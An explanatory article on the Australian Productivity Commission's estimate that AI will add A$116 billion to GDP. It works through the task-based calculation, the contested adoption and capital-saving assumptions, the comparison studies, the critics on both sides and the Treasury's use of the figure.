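# The Australian Productivity Commission's estimate of AI's economic benefit, and its critics

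## What the A$116 billion figure measures

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. In August 2025 it estimated that artificial intelligence would probably raise the country's multifactor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over ten years. It calculated that this would mean about 4.3% more output per hour worked and an extra A$116 billion of gross domestic product (GDP). The Commission's final report that December kept these figures and recommended that governments introduce AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Some critics think the estimate is too high, others think it is too low, and some doubt that it is reliable enough to support the policy conclusions drawn from it.

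On 13 December 2024, the Commission received a request from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda: economic dynamism, workforce skills, data and digital technology, care services, and energy. He asked it to quantify the benefits of reform where possible, including long-run effects on GDP. The data and digital inquiry, under commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson, produced the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The Commission released the interim report on 5 August 2025 and received more than 700 submissions in response. The final report is dated 10 December, and the government released it on 19 December with those of the other four inquiries.

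A long slump in productivity growth lay behind the request. Chalmers noted in the terms of reference that growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. In the Productivity Commission's *Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025), the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, said that growth had stalled since 2016. The Commission's *Annual productivity bulletin 2026* (2026) records a 0.5% fall in multifactor productivity in 2024-25, compared with average growth of 0.4% a year over the past two decades and 1.6% a year between 1994-95 and 2003-04. In *Productivity update*, the Commission's deputy chair, Alex Robson (2026), reported that output per hour fell by 0.2% over the year to June 2026.

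### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while multifactor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves with 100 hours of work, then adds 10% to its oven capacity and makes 1,080 loaves in the same hours. Its labour productivity rises 8%, from 10 loaves an hour to 10.8. If labour and capital each account for half of its costs, its combined inputs have grown by 5%, so its multifactor productivity rises by only about 3%. The rest of the labour productivity gain comes from the extra oven capacity.

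The Commission's 2.3% and 4.3% are therefore one forecast on two scales, and nobody should add them together. The second number is larger because a more productive economy normally invests more, so each hour of work ends up with more capital behind it. (The Commission gets from one to the other by dividing by the share of income that goes to workers, about 53%.)

### The wording of the estimate

The Commission summarises its estimate in box 1.1 of the final report. It starts from other people's studies, which put the effect of AI on multifactor productivity at between 0.5% and 13% over the next decade. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Commission considers gains "above 2.3%" likely, or 0.23 percentage points a year. It then makes what it labels a "back of the envelope estimate" of the effect on GDP. A 2.3% gain would imply labour productivity growth of about 4.3%. At current levels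 of population, working hours and employment, that would imply about an extra $116 billion of GDP over the next decade, in 2023-24 prices. A gain of 0.5%, the bottom of the range, would be worth about $26 billion. The Commission warns of "considerable uncertainty" about the size of the effect.

So "likely" describes the productivity gain, and the dollar figure is a rough conversion of that gain. The Commission also treats 2.3% as close to a minimum, and in its modelling appendix it writes "at least 2.3%". The $116 billion is therefore the value of the gain at that minimum, not the middle of a forecast range. The Commission gives no central estimate above it.

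The public versions left out much of this. Neither the August release nor the December one includes the phrase "back of the envelope". On 5 August 2025 the Commission said that AI "will likely add more than $116 billion" to economic activity over the next decade. In December it was much more cautious, calling AI "potentially a $116 billion productivity opportunity".

The headline numbers of 2.3%, 4.3% and $116 billion did not change between the interim and final reports, although the Commission had invited comment on its data and methods in August. The interim report also already used the "back of the envelope" label. The final version adds the price basis and a $26 billion low case to the box. The low case is the more useful addition because it shows that the estimate shrinks by more than three-quarters if the most pessimistic study is right. The gain per person also rose from $4,300 to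 $4,400, which is slightly odd, since dividing $116 billion by the final report's 2024 population figure of 27.2 million gives about $4,260, nearer the old figure.

### A level, and not a ten-year total

The $116 billion figure is a share of one year's output, although "an extra $116 billion over the next decade" sounds like a sum collected over ten years. It equals 4.34% of Australia's 2023-24 GDP of about $2.67 trillion, and 4.34% is the labour productivity gain before rounding.

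A nearby calculation in the Productivity Commission's appendix confirms that the $116 billion is an annual figure. The Commission values the benefits of better data use at 0.5% of labour productivity, and converts this to $13 billion by taking 0.5% of the same $2.67 trillion. It summarises that result as "$13 billion annually". It calculated the AI figure in the same way but left out the word "annually".

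Economists call this a level effect, a one-off rise in the size of annual GDP. By the end of the decade the economy would be producing about $116 billion more each year than it would have produced without the AI gain, and it would stay that much larger afterwards. What the gain adds up to along the way depends on how quickly it arrives, and the Commission sets out no path. Suppose it builds evenly, with $11.6 billion in the first year, $23.2 billion in the second and so on up to $116 billion in the tenth. The ten years then sum to about $638 billion. (This is the author's arithmetic, not the Commission's.)

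Misreading $116 billion as the ten-year total understates the Commission's estimate. If the gain again built evenly, that total would imply only $21 billion in the tenth year, or 0.8% of GDP. This corresponds to a multifactor productivity gain of about 0.4%, which is below the most pessimistic study in the Commission's own range. Most press reports repeated the ambiguity. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that AI could boost the economy by $116 billion and labour productivity by 4.3% over the next decade, which follows the Commission's wording and allows both readings.

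The estimate assumes "current levels of population, working hours and employment" (box 1.1), which means that the Commission applied the percentage to the economy as it stood in 2023-24. An economy that grew by 2% a year for other reasons would be about 22% larger after a decade, and 4.34% of it would be about $141 billion in the same prices. In that respect $116 billion is on the low side. But it could be too high if total working hours fall, because output per hour and GDP rise by the same percentage only if total hours stay the same. If AI reduced total hours by 1%, a 4.34% rise in output per hour would lift GDP by about 3.3%, or $88 billion. Such a reduction is a real possibility, since the Commission itself describes the overall effect of AI on jobs as highly uncertain.

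The figure refers to GDP as statisticians measure it. In box 1.1, the Commission says official statistics tend to understate new products and improvements in quality, particularly when the product is free. It cites an estimate that properly counting free digital content would have added 0.11 percentage points to annual US growth between 2005 and 2015. AI may well bring similar benefits that the national accounts miss.

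### The gain as a growth rate

Spread over ten years, 4.3% is roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. This figure is comparable with the annual productivity growth rates Australians usually hear, such as the 0.8% rise over the year to September 2025 in the Productivity Commission's *Quarterly productivity bulletin* (2025).

The 4.3% gain in labour productivity from AI is spread over ten years. Comparing it directly with annual growth of 0.9% would make AI seem worth nearly five times the ordinary rate of progress. If a country's labour productivity would grow by 0.9% a year without AI, it would rise by 9.4% over a decade. With the AI gain, the total would be about 14.1%, an average of 1.3% a year. AI would therefore increase the underlying growth rate by a little under half, which would still be a remarkable result for a single technology.

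Labour productivity in Australia rose by only 3.6% in total in the twelve years from June 2014 to June 2026, according to Robson. If the Commission is right, AI alone will contribute more than that in ten years. The comparison probably shows both how much is at stake and how bad the past twelve years have been.

The extra 0.4 percentage points of growth disappear once the level effect is complete. The Commission mentions that AI might raise growth permanently by speeding up science, which could take long-run gains well above 2.3%, but the $116 billion does not include this possibility.

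### The two $115 billion figures

Two other numbers in the Australian debate lie close enough to $116 billion to cause confusion, and on inspection they are the same number.

The $115 billion figure first appeared in July 2023 in *Australia's Generative AI opportunity*, by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. They looked only at generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and worked from a database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They judged that the technology could automate 22% of working time across the economy and assist with an equal share. Because they did not know how fast businesses would adopt it, they modelled three cases, worth $45 billion a year by 2030 with slow adoption, $75 billion with medium adoption and $115 billion with fast adoption. The range is 2% to 5% of the economy. About 70% of the value came from labour productivity,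 20% from better quality and 10% from new products and services. Microsoft's announcement, *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030*, gave only the fast-adoption figure in its title.

The Productivity Commission's submission to a Senate inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), cited the estimate of "up to $115 billion" by 2030, while cautioning that robust forward-looking estimates were difficult to make. It described the whole amount as productivity gains, a looser description than the original. The Commission published its own estimate fifteen months later.

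By then OpenAI had taken up the older estimate. *AI in Australia*, its July 2025 policy blueprint, says AI "is forecast to contribute A$115 billion a year" by 2030, or around $3,925 per person, and credits Microsoft and the Tech Council in a footnote. The blueprint presents the best of the three original scenarios as a forecast, omitting the slow and medium ones, and doesn't mention that the estimate covered only generative AI. Information Age reported that a later report funded by OpenAI put the contribution at up to $142 billion a year by 2030, including $112 billion from wider use of AI.

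The Commission derived its $116 billion figure by revising academic estimates, and it represents slower gains than the fast scenario from Microsoft and the Tech Council. In that scenario, AI adds 5% to the economy within about seven years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with the Commission's 0.4. The two dollar amounts have different origins and are nearly equal by coincidence, so neither corroborates the other.

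Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems at the University of Sydney, argued in *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) that the evidence for such a sum was thin. His objections were to OpenAI's claims and do not apply to the Commission's estimate. He published on 1 August 2025, four days before the Commission's interim report, which he mentions as still to come. Gal objected that OpenAI had a commercial interest in Australian regulation, that its stories about AI at companies such as Moderna and Canva lacked performance data, and that it blamed Australia's productivity gap with the United States on low digital investment without showing this to be the cause.

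Gal expects the economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of computers and the internet did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. He cites studies in which about 40% of US adults use generative AI, but the technology accounts for less than 5% of work hours and has raised labour productivity by less than 1%. That evidence is hard to reconcile with a forecast of $115 billion a year by 2030. It is more consistent with the Commission's estimate, since a gain that built evenly to 4.3% over ten years would also be below 1% after two years.

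## How the estimate is calculated, and where its assumptions are contested

The Commission adapted a short calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changing two of its assumptions, rather than building a model of the Australian economy. Appendix B.2 of the final report gives every input, so a reader can reproduce the $116 billion estimate with a calculator and see which inputs affect it most.

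### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's numbers

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. As the Productivity Commission applies it, the economy's multifactor productivity gain equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average gain in the affected part. For example, if bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more from the same inputs. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) states that the theorem applies so long as AI works by cutting costs or raising productivity in particular tasks. Forecasts of this kind, called task-based estimates, leave out new products and the wider adjustments that follow as an economy reorganises.

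Acemoglu estimates that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could in principle do them or speed them up. He assumes that using AI will be profitable in 23% of these, which gives 4.6% of economic activity. In the affected tasks, AI saves 21.5% of labour. Since labour accounts for 53.5% of income in the affected industries, this saving amounts to an 11.5% productivity gain. Multiplying 4.6% by 11.5% gives an overall productivity gain of 0.53% over ten years.

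The Commission keeps the 20% and the 21.5%. It raises the adoption rate from 23% to 70%, and it assumes that half of AI uses save capital as well as labour, which lifts the gain per affected task to 16.4%. It then divides by Australia's labour share, 53%, to get from multifactor to labour productivity:

20% × 70% × 16.4% = 2.3%

2.3% ÷ 0.53 = 4.3%

The table varies these inputs one or two at a time. The author calculated every figure except the Commission's own estimate, using the Australian labour share throughout, which changes Acemoglu's 11.5% to 11.4%.

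| Case | Adoption rate | Gain per affected task | Multifactor productivity | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's assumptions | 23% | 11.4% | 0.52% | $26 billion |
| Higher task gain only | 23% | 16.4% | 0.76% | $38 billion |
| Higher adoption only | 70% | 11.4% | 1.60% | $80 billion |
| The Commission's estimate | 70% | 16.4% | 2.30% | $116 billion |
| Custom-system rate for all uses | 50% | 16.4% | 1.64% | $83 billion |
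| Prebuilt-system rate for all uses | 90% | 16.4% | 2.96% | $149 billion |
| No growth in capital | 70% | 16.4% | 2.30% | $61 billion |

Raising the adoption rate triples the estimate, while the higher task gain adds only 44%. Most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and the Commission's therefore comes from the 70% adoption rate.

### Exposure: 20% of tasks

The exposure figure comes from work first circulated in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could speed up significantly. The Commission keeps Acemoglu's 20% without arguing for it, and that figure is probably too low.

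The share of jobs counted as exposed depends heavily on how exposure is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same task ratings but classes about 42% of US jobs as exposed, counting a job if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, found estimates ranging from 18.5% for advanced economies to 68% for the United Kingdom. The high figures came from a study that rated workers' abilities instead of their tasks.

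It would be a mistake to put 42% into the Commission's formula, because that figure is a share of jobs, not tasks, and its broader definition includes work where AI helps less. The substitution would more than double the result, to about $244 billion, but if exposure doubled and the average saving halved, the estimate would be unchanged.

Technical progress is a better reason to raise the figure. The 2023 ratings covered the language models of that time, but the leading models of late 2026 also work as agents that carry out long software jobs with little supervision. New ratings would probably put more than a fifth of tasks within reach.

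It is less clear whether an American number applies to Australia. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 US industries, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. The Commission acknowledges that the mix of industries affects the gains but does not adjust for it.

### Adoption: from 23% to 70%

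Acemoglu's 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that involve looking at things, such as reading x-rays or inspecting goods for defects. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate an automated system would have to be, estimated what it would cost over five years, and compared that with the cost of the labour it would replace. A bakery with five bakers, for example, would save about US$14,000 a year by automating the inspection of its ingredients, but the engineering work on a typical system costs about US$1.8 million up front. They found that automation was worthwhile for an individual firm on only 23% of vision tasks, measured by the wages paid for them.

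The Commission considers this too low for a ten-year forecast because computing is getting cheaper, firms can buy a ready-made system instead of building one, and a language model can support far more kinds of work than a vision system. It therefore assumes that half of adoption will involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of exposed tasks, and half will involve prebuilt ones, profitable for 90%. This even split, for which the Commission cites no evidence, gives an average of 70%.

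The 50% figure is weakly supported, because the fall in computing costs does not justify it alone. Aghion and Bunel took a 22% annual fall in computing costs and read the result off projections by Svanberg and colleagues. But those projections assume that the cost of the whole system falls by 10%, 20% or 50% a year, and computing is only one part of that cost. Svanberg and colleagues expected engineering and data to become cheaper less predictably, and they found that changes in the price of computing had relatively little effect on adoption. Even when they made data and computing free and assumed only a small engineering team, the profitable share reached just 49%. They called those assumptions "extremely aggressive", though the assumptions look less extreme now that AI can do much of the programming.

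The 90% is rounded up from the 88% that Svanberg and colleagues calculated for a single system performing every instance of a task across the US economy. They doubted that suppliers could reach that scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find cancers in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share the data needed for training, and signing up thousands of customers is expensive. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article from members of the same team, describes costly customisation as the main step between a few general systems and use throughout the economy. Australia has about a twelfth of the US population, although this matters less if suppliers sell the same product in both countries.

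More recent work by most of the team widens the gap between the rates for custom and prebuilt systems. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled firms that could automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found it worthwhile to automate work accounting for 10.8% of vision-task pay when each firm needs its own system, 96.7% when firms in the same narrow industry group share one, and 99.6% when the whole economy does. They regard the last case as an upper bound and sharing within industries as realistic in the near term. Averaging 10.8% and 96.7%, as the Commission averaged its two rates, gives 54% adoption and about $89 billion of extra GDP. (This too is the author's arithmetic, and it assumes no further fall in costs.) The evidence supports the Commission's rate for prebuilt systems but undermines its rate for custom ones,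 and the wider gap makes the estimate more sensitive to the Commission's unsupported even split between them.

Computer vision may also not be the right guide. Vision tasks made up only 1.6% of US non-farm pay in the 2024 study, yet the Commission derives both parts of its adoption rate from that study and applies the rate to 20% of the economy. The Commission argues that language models should do better, and its price comparison is persuasive. Premium access to a chatbot costs around $40 a month, while each 1% rise in an average Australian worker's productivity is worth $150 a month, so the subscription pays for itself if productivity rises by about 0.3%. On that basis, 70% looks low for ordinary office work. Svanberg and colleagues also thought that language systems would transfer between settings more easily than vision systems, although they expected specialised knowledge to require further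 training.

But a subscription is often the smallest part of the cost. A Treasury analysis from September 2026, quoted in Information Age, found that productivity gains require investment in "processes, business models, management practices and workforce skills". Firms may also take years to adopt profitable uses. The Commission's formula equates profitable use with actual use, although the Commission says in the appendix that delays in uptake may reduce the gains.

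The same Treasury analysis offers the best recent check. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, reports that Treasury found two-thirds of Australian businesses have adopted AI in some form, but fewer than 10% describe their adoption as significant. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Commission's 70%, because Treasury counted businesses and the Commission counts tasks. In one American study that Svanberg and colleagues cite, fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms had 18% of all employees. Treasury's figures also describe an early stage of adoption, while the Commission's rate applies to the whole decade.

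It is hard to say how long the rest will take. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), technology can take several years to affect measured productivity because firms need time to embed it. According to Aghion and Bunel, electricity took about thirty years. Given this uncertainty, a range of adoption speeds would have been more informative than a single rate. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a policy brief on work by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues, uses slow, medium and fast adoption. In the countries most exposed to AI, the highest projected gain is about three times the lowest.

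Even if 70% is right, multiplying it by an unchanged gain per task may overstate the benefit. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation proceeds gradually, firms switch from workers to machines when the two cost the same. The switch produces no productivity growth, and the benefit comes later, as the machines improve. Tasks that become profitable to automate only because costs fall during the decade will therefore bring smaller net savings than those that were profitable at the start. If the additional 47% of exposed tasks yielded half the assumed gain on average, the estimate would drop to about $77 billion. This objection applies mainly to expensive custom systems, because a $40 chatbot that saves a few hours a month is already far past the break-even point.

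### The labour saving: 21.5%

The 21.5% figure starts from two experiments with early generative AI. In one, customer service staff at a US firm used an assistant that suggested replies. In the other, professionals did writing tasks with ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel put the gains at 14% for the customer service staff in the first month, rising to about 25% later, and at 40% for the ChatGPT users. Acemoglu's average of 27% matches the average of the 14% and 40% figures. He left out a study that found a 56% gain for programmers because he considered its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it, used the later customer service figure and arrived at an average of 40%.

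Acemoglu then allowed for harder work by applying the 27% saving only to the 72.6% of exposed tasks he considered easy, and a 7% saving to the other 27.4%, which gives 21.5% overall. The Commission calls this figure "conservative but reasonable", mainly because most of the experiments used older models. It cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in which newer systems, able to look up documents or reason step by step, improved the quality of complex legal work where earlier models had not. This is direct evidence against a permanent 7% ceiling on hard tasks, although better quality is not the same as time saved.

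However, saving time on one step of a job may not speed up the whole job. *AI Economics* (2026), an essay on these estimates, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. The experiments measured fairly self-contained work, so they could not capture such delays. An AI agent that handles several steps in a row would remove some of these delays, but not the wait for court dates.

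The first three assumptions together imply that AI will save about 3% of all working time, by affecting 14% of activity and saving 21.5% of the labour there. The Commission cites a 2024 US survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which time savings already amounted to 1.4% of work hours, nearly half of that. The survey does not show an equal productivity gain, because saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more. Still, it suggests that a 3% time saving is a modest target for the next ten years, even though some of the steps leading to it are shaky.

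### Capital savings: from 11.4% to 16.4%

Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only labour. The Commission illustrates this with a factory that needs eight workers instead of ten but still needs the whole factory. In its contrasting example, a software company that needs eight programmers instead of ten also needs only eight laptops and 80% of its office. The saving then applies to all costs, so the Commission does not scale it down by the labour share. The Commission assumes that half of AI uses are of each kind, which it calls a "conservative middle-ground".

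The reasoning works well for office jobs, where an employee who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk. But firms need time to give up office space, and AI needs capital of its own. The Australian Treasury (2026) estimates the pipeline of data centre investment at $150 billion by 2030. Not all of that will serve Australian users of AI, but the part that does is a cost that offsets savings on computers and office space.

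The even split is a guess. The estimate would be $80 billion if every use saved labour alone, and about $152 billion if every use saved capital too.

### From 2.3% to 4.3%

In the last step, the Commission divides by the labour share, a method it takes from Acemoglu and describes as an approximation. The method is correct if the capital stock grows at the same rate as output.

In growth accounting, if hours worked are fixed, output growth equals multifactor productivity growth plus capital's share of income (47%) times capital growth. If multifactor productivity grows by 2.3% and capital by 4.3%, capital adds about 2 percentage points to output growth, bringing it to 4.3%. In dollars, about $61 billion of the $116 billion comes from AI making existing labour and capital more productive, and the other $55 billion comes from additional investment.

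Higher productivity makes new equipment and buildings more profitable, so it is reasonable to expect some of this investment. But it may not all arrive within ten years, especially if firms adopt AI late in the decade. The Commission itself notes that multifactor gains may be about half the size of labour productivity gains, following Acemoglu, or about two-thirds, following Filippucci and colleagues. Using two-thirds would reduce the estimate to about $92 billion.

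This step also magnifies the effect of the assumption about capital savings. Where AI saves only labour, the Commission multiplies the saving by the labour share and later divides by it, so a 21.5% labour saving becomes a 21.5% gain in labour productivity. Where AI also saves capital, the Commission only divides, so the gain is 41%. The average gain across affected tasks is 31%, nearly one and a half times the original labour saving.

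With additional investment, some of the extra output has to replace equipment as it wears out, and some of the income goes to foreign investors. Australians' incomes would therefore rise by less than the $116 billion increase in GDP.

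## Whether a gain above 2.3% is likely

The Productivity Commission supports its calculation by comparing it with seven earlier studies, most of which gave higher figures. How much support it needs depends on what kind of claim 2.3% is. The Commission writes that gains of at least 2.3% "appear likely" but are "not guaranteed". This is a stronger claim than a central forecast, which the outcome is about as likely to fall below as to exceed, but a weaker one than a lower bound, which the outcome should almost never fall below. The Commission gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 90%.

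### The seven studies

Five of the studies are task-based: Acemoglu's, Aghion and Bunel's, one by Filippucci and colleagues, and two on the European Union, by Antonin Bergeaud (2024) and Florian Misch and colleagues (2025). Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani (2023), economists at Goldman Sachs, combined savings in labour costs with the effects on workers who keep their jobs and on those who have to find new ones. Michael Chui and colleagues (2023), at the consultancy McKinsey, based their estimate on the benefits they expected from particular uses of AI in each industry. The table gives the results as the Commission reports them, some of which are annual growth rates that it multiplied by ten.

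| Study | Economy | Gain over ten years | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.53% | Not given | 4.6% of activity improved by 11.5% |
| Misch and colleagues | European Union | 1.1% (over five years) | Not given | Task-based |
| Bergeaud | European Union | 2.9% | 1.3% to 4.5% | 17.2% of activity improved by 16.8% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Canada | 5.7% | 2.3% to 7.5% | 19% of activity improved by 30% |
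| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 6.8% | 0.7% to 12.4% | 30% of activity improved by 22.8% |
| Chui and colleagues | United States | 3% to 7% (labour productivity) | Not given | Benefits of uses by industry |
| Briggs and Kodnani | United States | 15% (labour productivity) | 3% to 30% | Labour savings and effects on workers |

The 13% at the top of the Commission's range comes from a second exercise by Aghion and Bunel, who asked how much AI would add if it matched earlier technological revolutions.

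The Commission considers Acemoglu's result too pessimistic and sets aside the one from Misch and colleagues because they use the same 23% adoption rate. It then points out that most of the remaining estimates are well above 2.3%. Setting aside the result from Misch and colleagues is reasonable because raising their adoption rate alone to 70% would lift it from 1.1% to about 3.3%.

But the high estimates share assumptions too, and the Commission does not discount them for that. Aghion and Bunel revised Acemoglu's calculation, much as the Commission did later, and used some of the same experiments. The Commission took its 50% adoption rate for custom systems from Aghion and Bunel, and its argument about capital savings from Filippucci and colleagues. If experiments overstate what AI does for an ordinary firm, all these estimates are too high. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence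 than agreement among five separate measurements would be.

Converted at half to two-thirds, the low ends of the Chui and the Briggs and Kodnani ranges both correspond to multifactor gains of between 1.5% and 2%. This means that four of the five remaining studies have a low end below 2.3%, and the fifth has a low end of exactly 2.3%. The studies therefore give some support to "likely above 2.3%" but very little to 2.3% as a floor.

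The task-based studies do support the Commission's case in another way. The Commission assumes that AI will affect 14% of economic activity and improve it by 16.4%. Both numbers are lower than those used by Bergeaud, by Filippucci and colleagues, and by Aghion and Bunel. If the gain per task were 30%, as Filippucci and colleagues assume, AI would need to affect less than 8% of activity to raise productivity by 2.3%.

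None of the seven studies models Australia. Four cover the United States, two cover the European Union and one covers Canada. Canada is probably the closest match because it is also a rich country with a large mining industry. The Commission notes that richer economies tend to gain more.

Other estimates fall both above and below the Commission's. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper by Filippucci's team, puts the gain in multifactor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, or about 2.5% to 6% over a decade. That whole range is above the Commission's 2.3%, though the table already includes an estimate from this team. Two American estimates are lower. In a July 2026 comparison, Germany's state development bank, KfW (2026), lists a US Congressional Budget Office forecast that AI will make American GDP 1.0% higher by 2036. The Commission's equivalent figure, a 4.3% gain in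 GDP, is more than four times as large. A 2025 estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 0.3 percentage points of GDP growth a year, is about three-quarters of the Commission's.

A multifactor productivity gain above 2.3% is more likely than not. The best reason to expect one is that AI has improved since the experiments and task ratings of 2023, so two of the Commission's inputs are probably too low. The main reason for doubt is still the 70% adoption rate.

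### Research, new industries and other omissions

A task-based estimate values research poorly because it counts only savings on work people already do. Suppose research makes up 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The formula gives a one-time gain of 0.4%. But research is meant to find better ways of doing everything else. If the additional discoveries raised productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the economy would gain a further 1% after ten years and 2% after twenty, which the formula would leave out. It also leaves out industries that do not exist yet, because they have no tasks to count.

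The Commission accepts this, citing the transistor, the computer and the world wide web as discoveries that made today's digital economy possible.

The omission looks more serious at the end of 2026 than it did when the Commission published its estimate. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Chalmers wrote in *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026) that AI has the potential to be "self-developing", meaning it may help build its own successors. If it does, a forecast based on the models of 2023 to 2025 will soon be out of date.

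The effect of faster research on Australian GDP by 2035 is uncertain. A proof can be finished in days, but a new drug needs clinical trials and a new material needs a factory. Most of the discoveries will also happen overseas, so Australia's gains will depend on how fast its firms adopt them. Leaving faster research out of a ten-year minimum is reasonable, but leaving it out of a central forecast, or any forecast for 2050, would be much harder to justify.

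The Commission names several other effects missing from its formula. Gains could be larger if savings in one industry lower costs in others, as when cheaper accounting helps every business that pays an accountant. They could be smaller if uptake is slow or competition is weak, since a few dominant suppliers might keep much of the benefit or shut out new firms. They could also be smaller if workers move into less productive industries. For instance, if AI reduces the need for office staff and more of them go into aged care, average productivity across the economy will rise by less than the gains in offices suggest.

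Free services and quality improvements that official statistics miss would make AI worth more to Australians, but they wouldn't count towards a 2.3% rise in measured productivity. Early investment in AI can even slow measured productivity growth for a time, because statisticians count the hours staff spend reorganising a business but miss much of the value this work creates.

### Critics on both sides

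Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, has contrasted the Commission's estimate with Acemoglu's, which is less than a quarter as large. This is weak evidence against the Commission's estimate unless Santow can also defend Acemoglu's 23% adoption rate. A stronger criticism is that the Commission's assumptions are unproven, which is clearly true of its assumptions that AI systems are split evenly between custom and prebuilt, and that AI uses are split evenly between those that save capital and those that don't.

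The think tank Per Capita has objected that the evidence for AI's benefits is uneven. That description is fair, since experiments have found large time savings while the effects in national statistics are barely visible. Uneven evidence justifies a wider range of estimates, but doesn't by itself justify a lower figure.

Much of the scepticism in the Australian press is about the Treasury's assumption that labour productivity will grow by 1.2% a year from all causes, not the Commission's estimate for AI. MacroBusiness' *Labor glosses over productivity recession* (2026) calls the Treasury's figure "overly optimistic", and Switzer (2026), in *2065*, reports that economists consider it too high.

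Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank, makes the opposite criticism. In September 2026, he argued in The Point, the institute's news and opinion site, that the government talks about AI as a revolution but publishes estimates of a modest improvement. He wrote that even an extra $116 billion would make AI a minority contributor to productivity growth, and that $26 billion would be "almost invisible". In his view, if the Commission is right, AI will have fallen far short of human intelligence and failed by its makers' own standard.

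The $116 billion figure is the value of a gain that the Commission expects AI to exceed, but Browne treats it as the top of the Commission's range, with $26 billion as the bottom. The range extends to 13%, which the same conversion would value at roughly $650 billion, although such a simple method is unreliable for a change that large.

Browne's argument about human intelligence is partly right. The Commission's inputs do describe limited AI, since a system able to do all office work as well as a person would affect far more than 20% of tasks and save far more than 21.5% of the labour in them. But a small economic gain would not prove that the technology was weak, because capable AI can also have small effects if firms are slow to reorganise, if customers insist on a human or the law requires one, or if the remaining steps in a job take as long as before. Browne himself calls current models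 "already brilliant" but notes that they have had little observable effect on the wider economy.

He also mentions that some early corporate users found AI cost more than it was worth once suppliers stopped subsidising prices. Higher prices would weaken the Commission's comparison of a $40 monthly subscription with the $150 value of a 1% productivity gain. An ordinary chatbot would probably still be worth paying for, since even at ten times the price a worker would need to become only 2.7% more productive to cover the cost. The comparison is less reassuring for AI agents that run for hours and bill by use.

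### What the Treasury did with the estimate

Chalmers welcomed the Commission's figure when it first appeared, Rintoul reported in The Nightly (*AI is a ‘Game-Changer’*). A year later, on 1 September 2026, Chalmers published an article drawing on a Treasury paper about the economics of AI. The paper describes AI as the first credible source of faster global productivity growth in almost two decades, but uses the Commission's estimate cautiously. According to the paper, as quoted by Grattan, the estimate implies that AI will generate "some, but not all" of the productivity growth the Treasury assumes.

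The Commission's gain of about 0.4 percentage points a year is roughly a third of the assumed 1.2%. The other 0.8 points have to come from elsewhere. The Treasury puts current underlying growth at 0.5% to 0.8% a year, so adding the Commission's gain gives 0.9% to 1.2%. The assumption therefore holds only if underlying growth is at the very top of that range. (This is the author's arithmetic, and it ignores any contribution AI is already making.)

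The Treasury describes two other scenarios. In the upside scenario, AI speeds up innovation around the world and the results spread to Australia, and long-term growth could reach 1.5% to 2% a year. This scenario includes the faster innovation that the Commission's formula leaves out. In the other scenario, AI advances and spreads slowly while other problems persist, and growth could stay at 0.5% to 0.8%.

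Some reports misreported these numbers. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026) attributes gains of 1.2% a year to AI alone, but the Treasury attributed "some, but not all" of the gains to AI. Information Age described the 1.5% to 2% as a boost from AI, but it is the total growth rate in the optimistic scenario.

The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, published three weeks later, also uses the 1.2% assumption and looks ahead to 2066. It describes AI as "a defining influence on the economy" over the next 40 years and projects average GDP growth of 2% a year, down from 3% over the past 40. Productivity growth of 1.2% a year would raise output per hour by 61% over 40 years, whereas 0.8% would raise it by 38%.

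The Commission's estimate is of a one-off gain over ten years, which covers only the first quarter of the period to 2066. For AI to keep contributing after that, the Treasury needs either repeated gains of the same size or a lasting increase in innovation, and the Commission has estimated neither.

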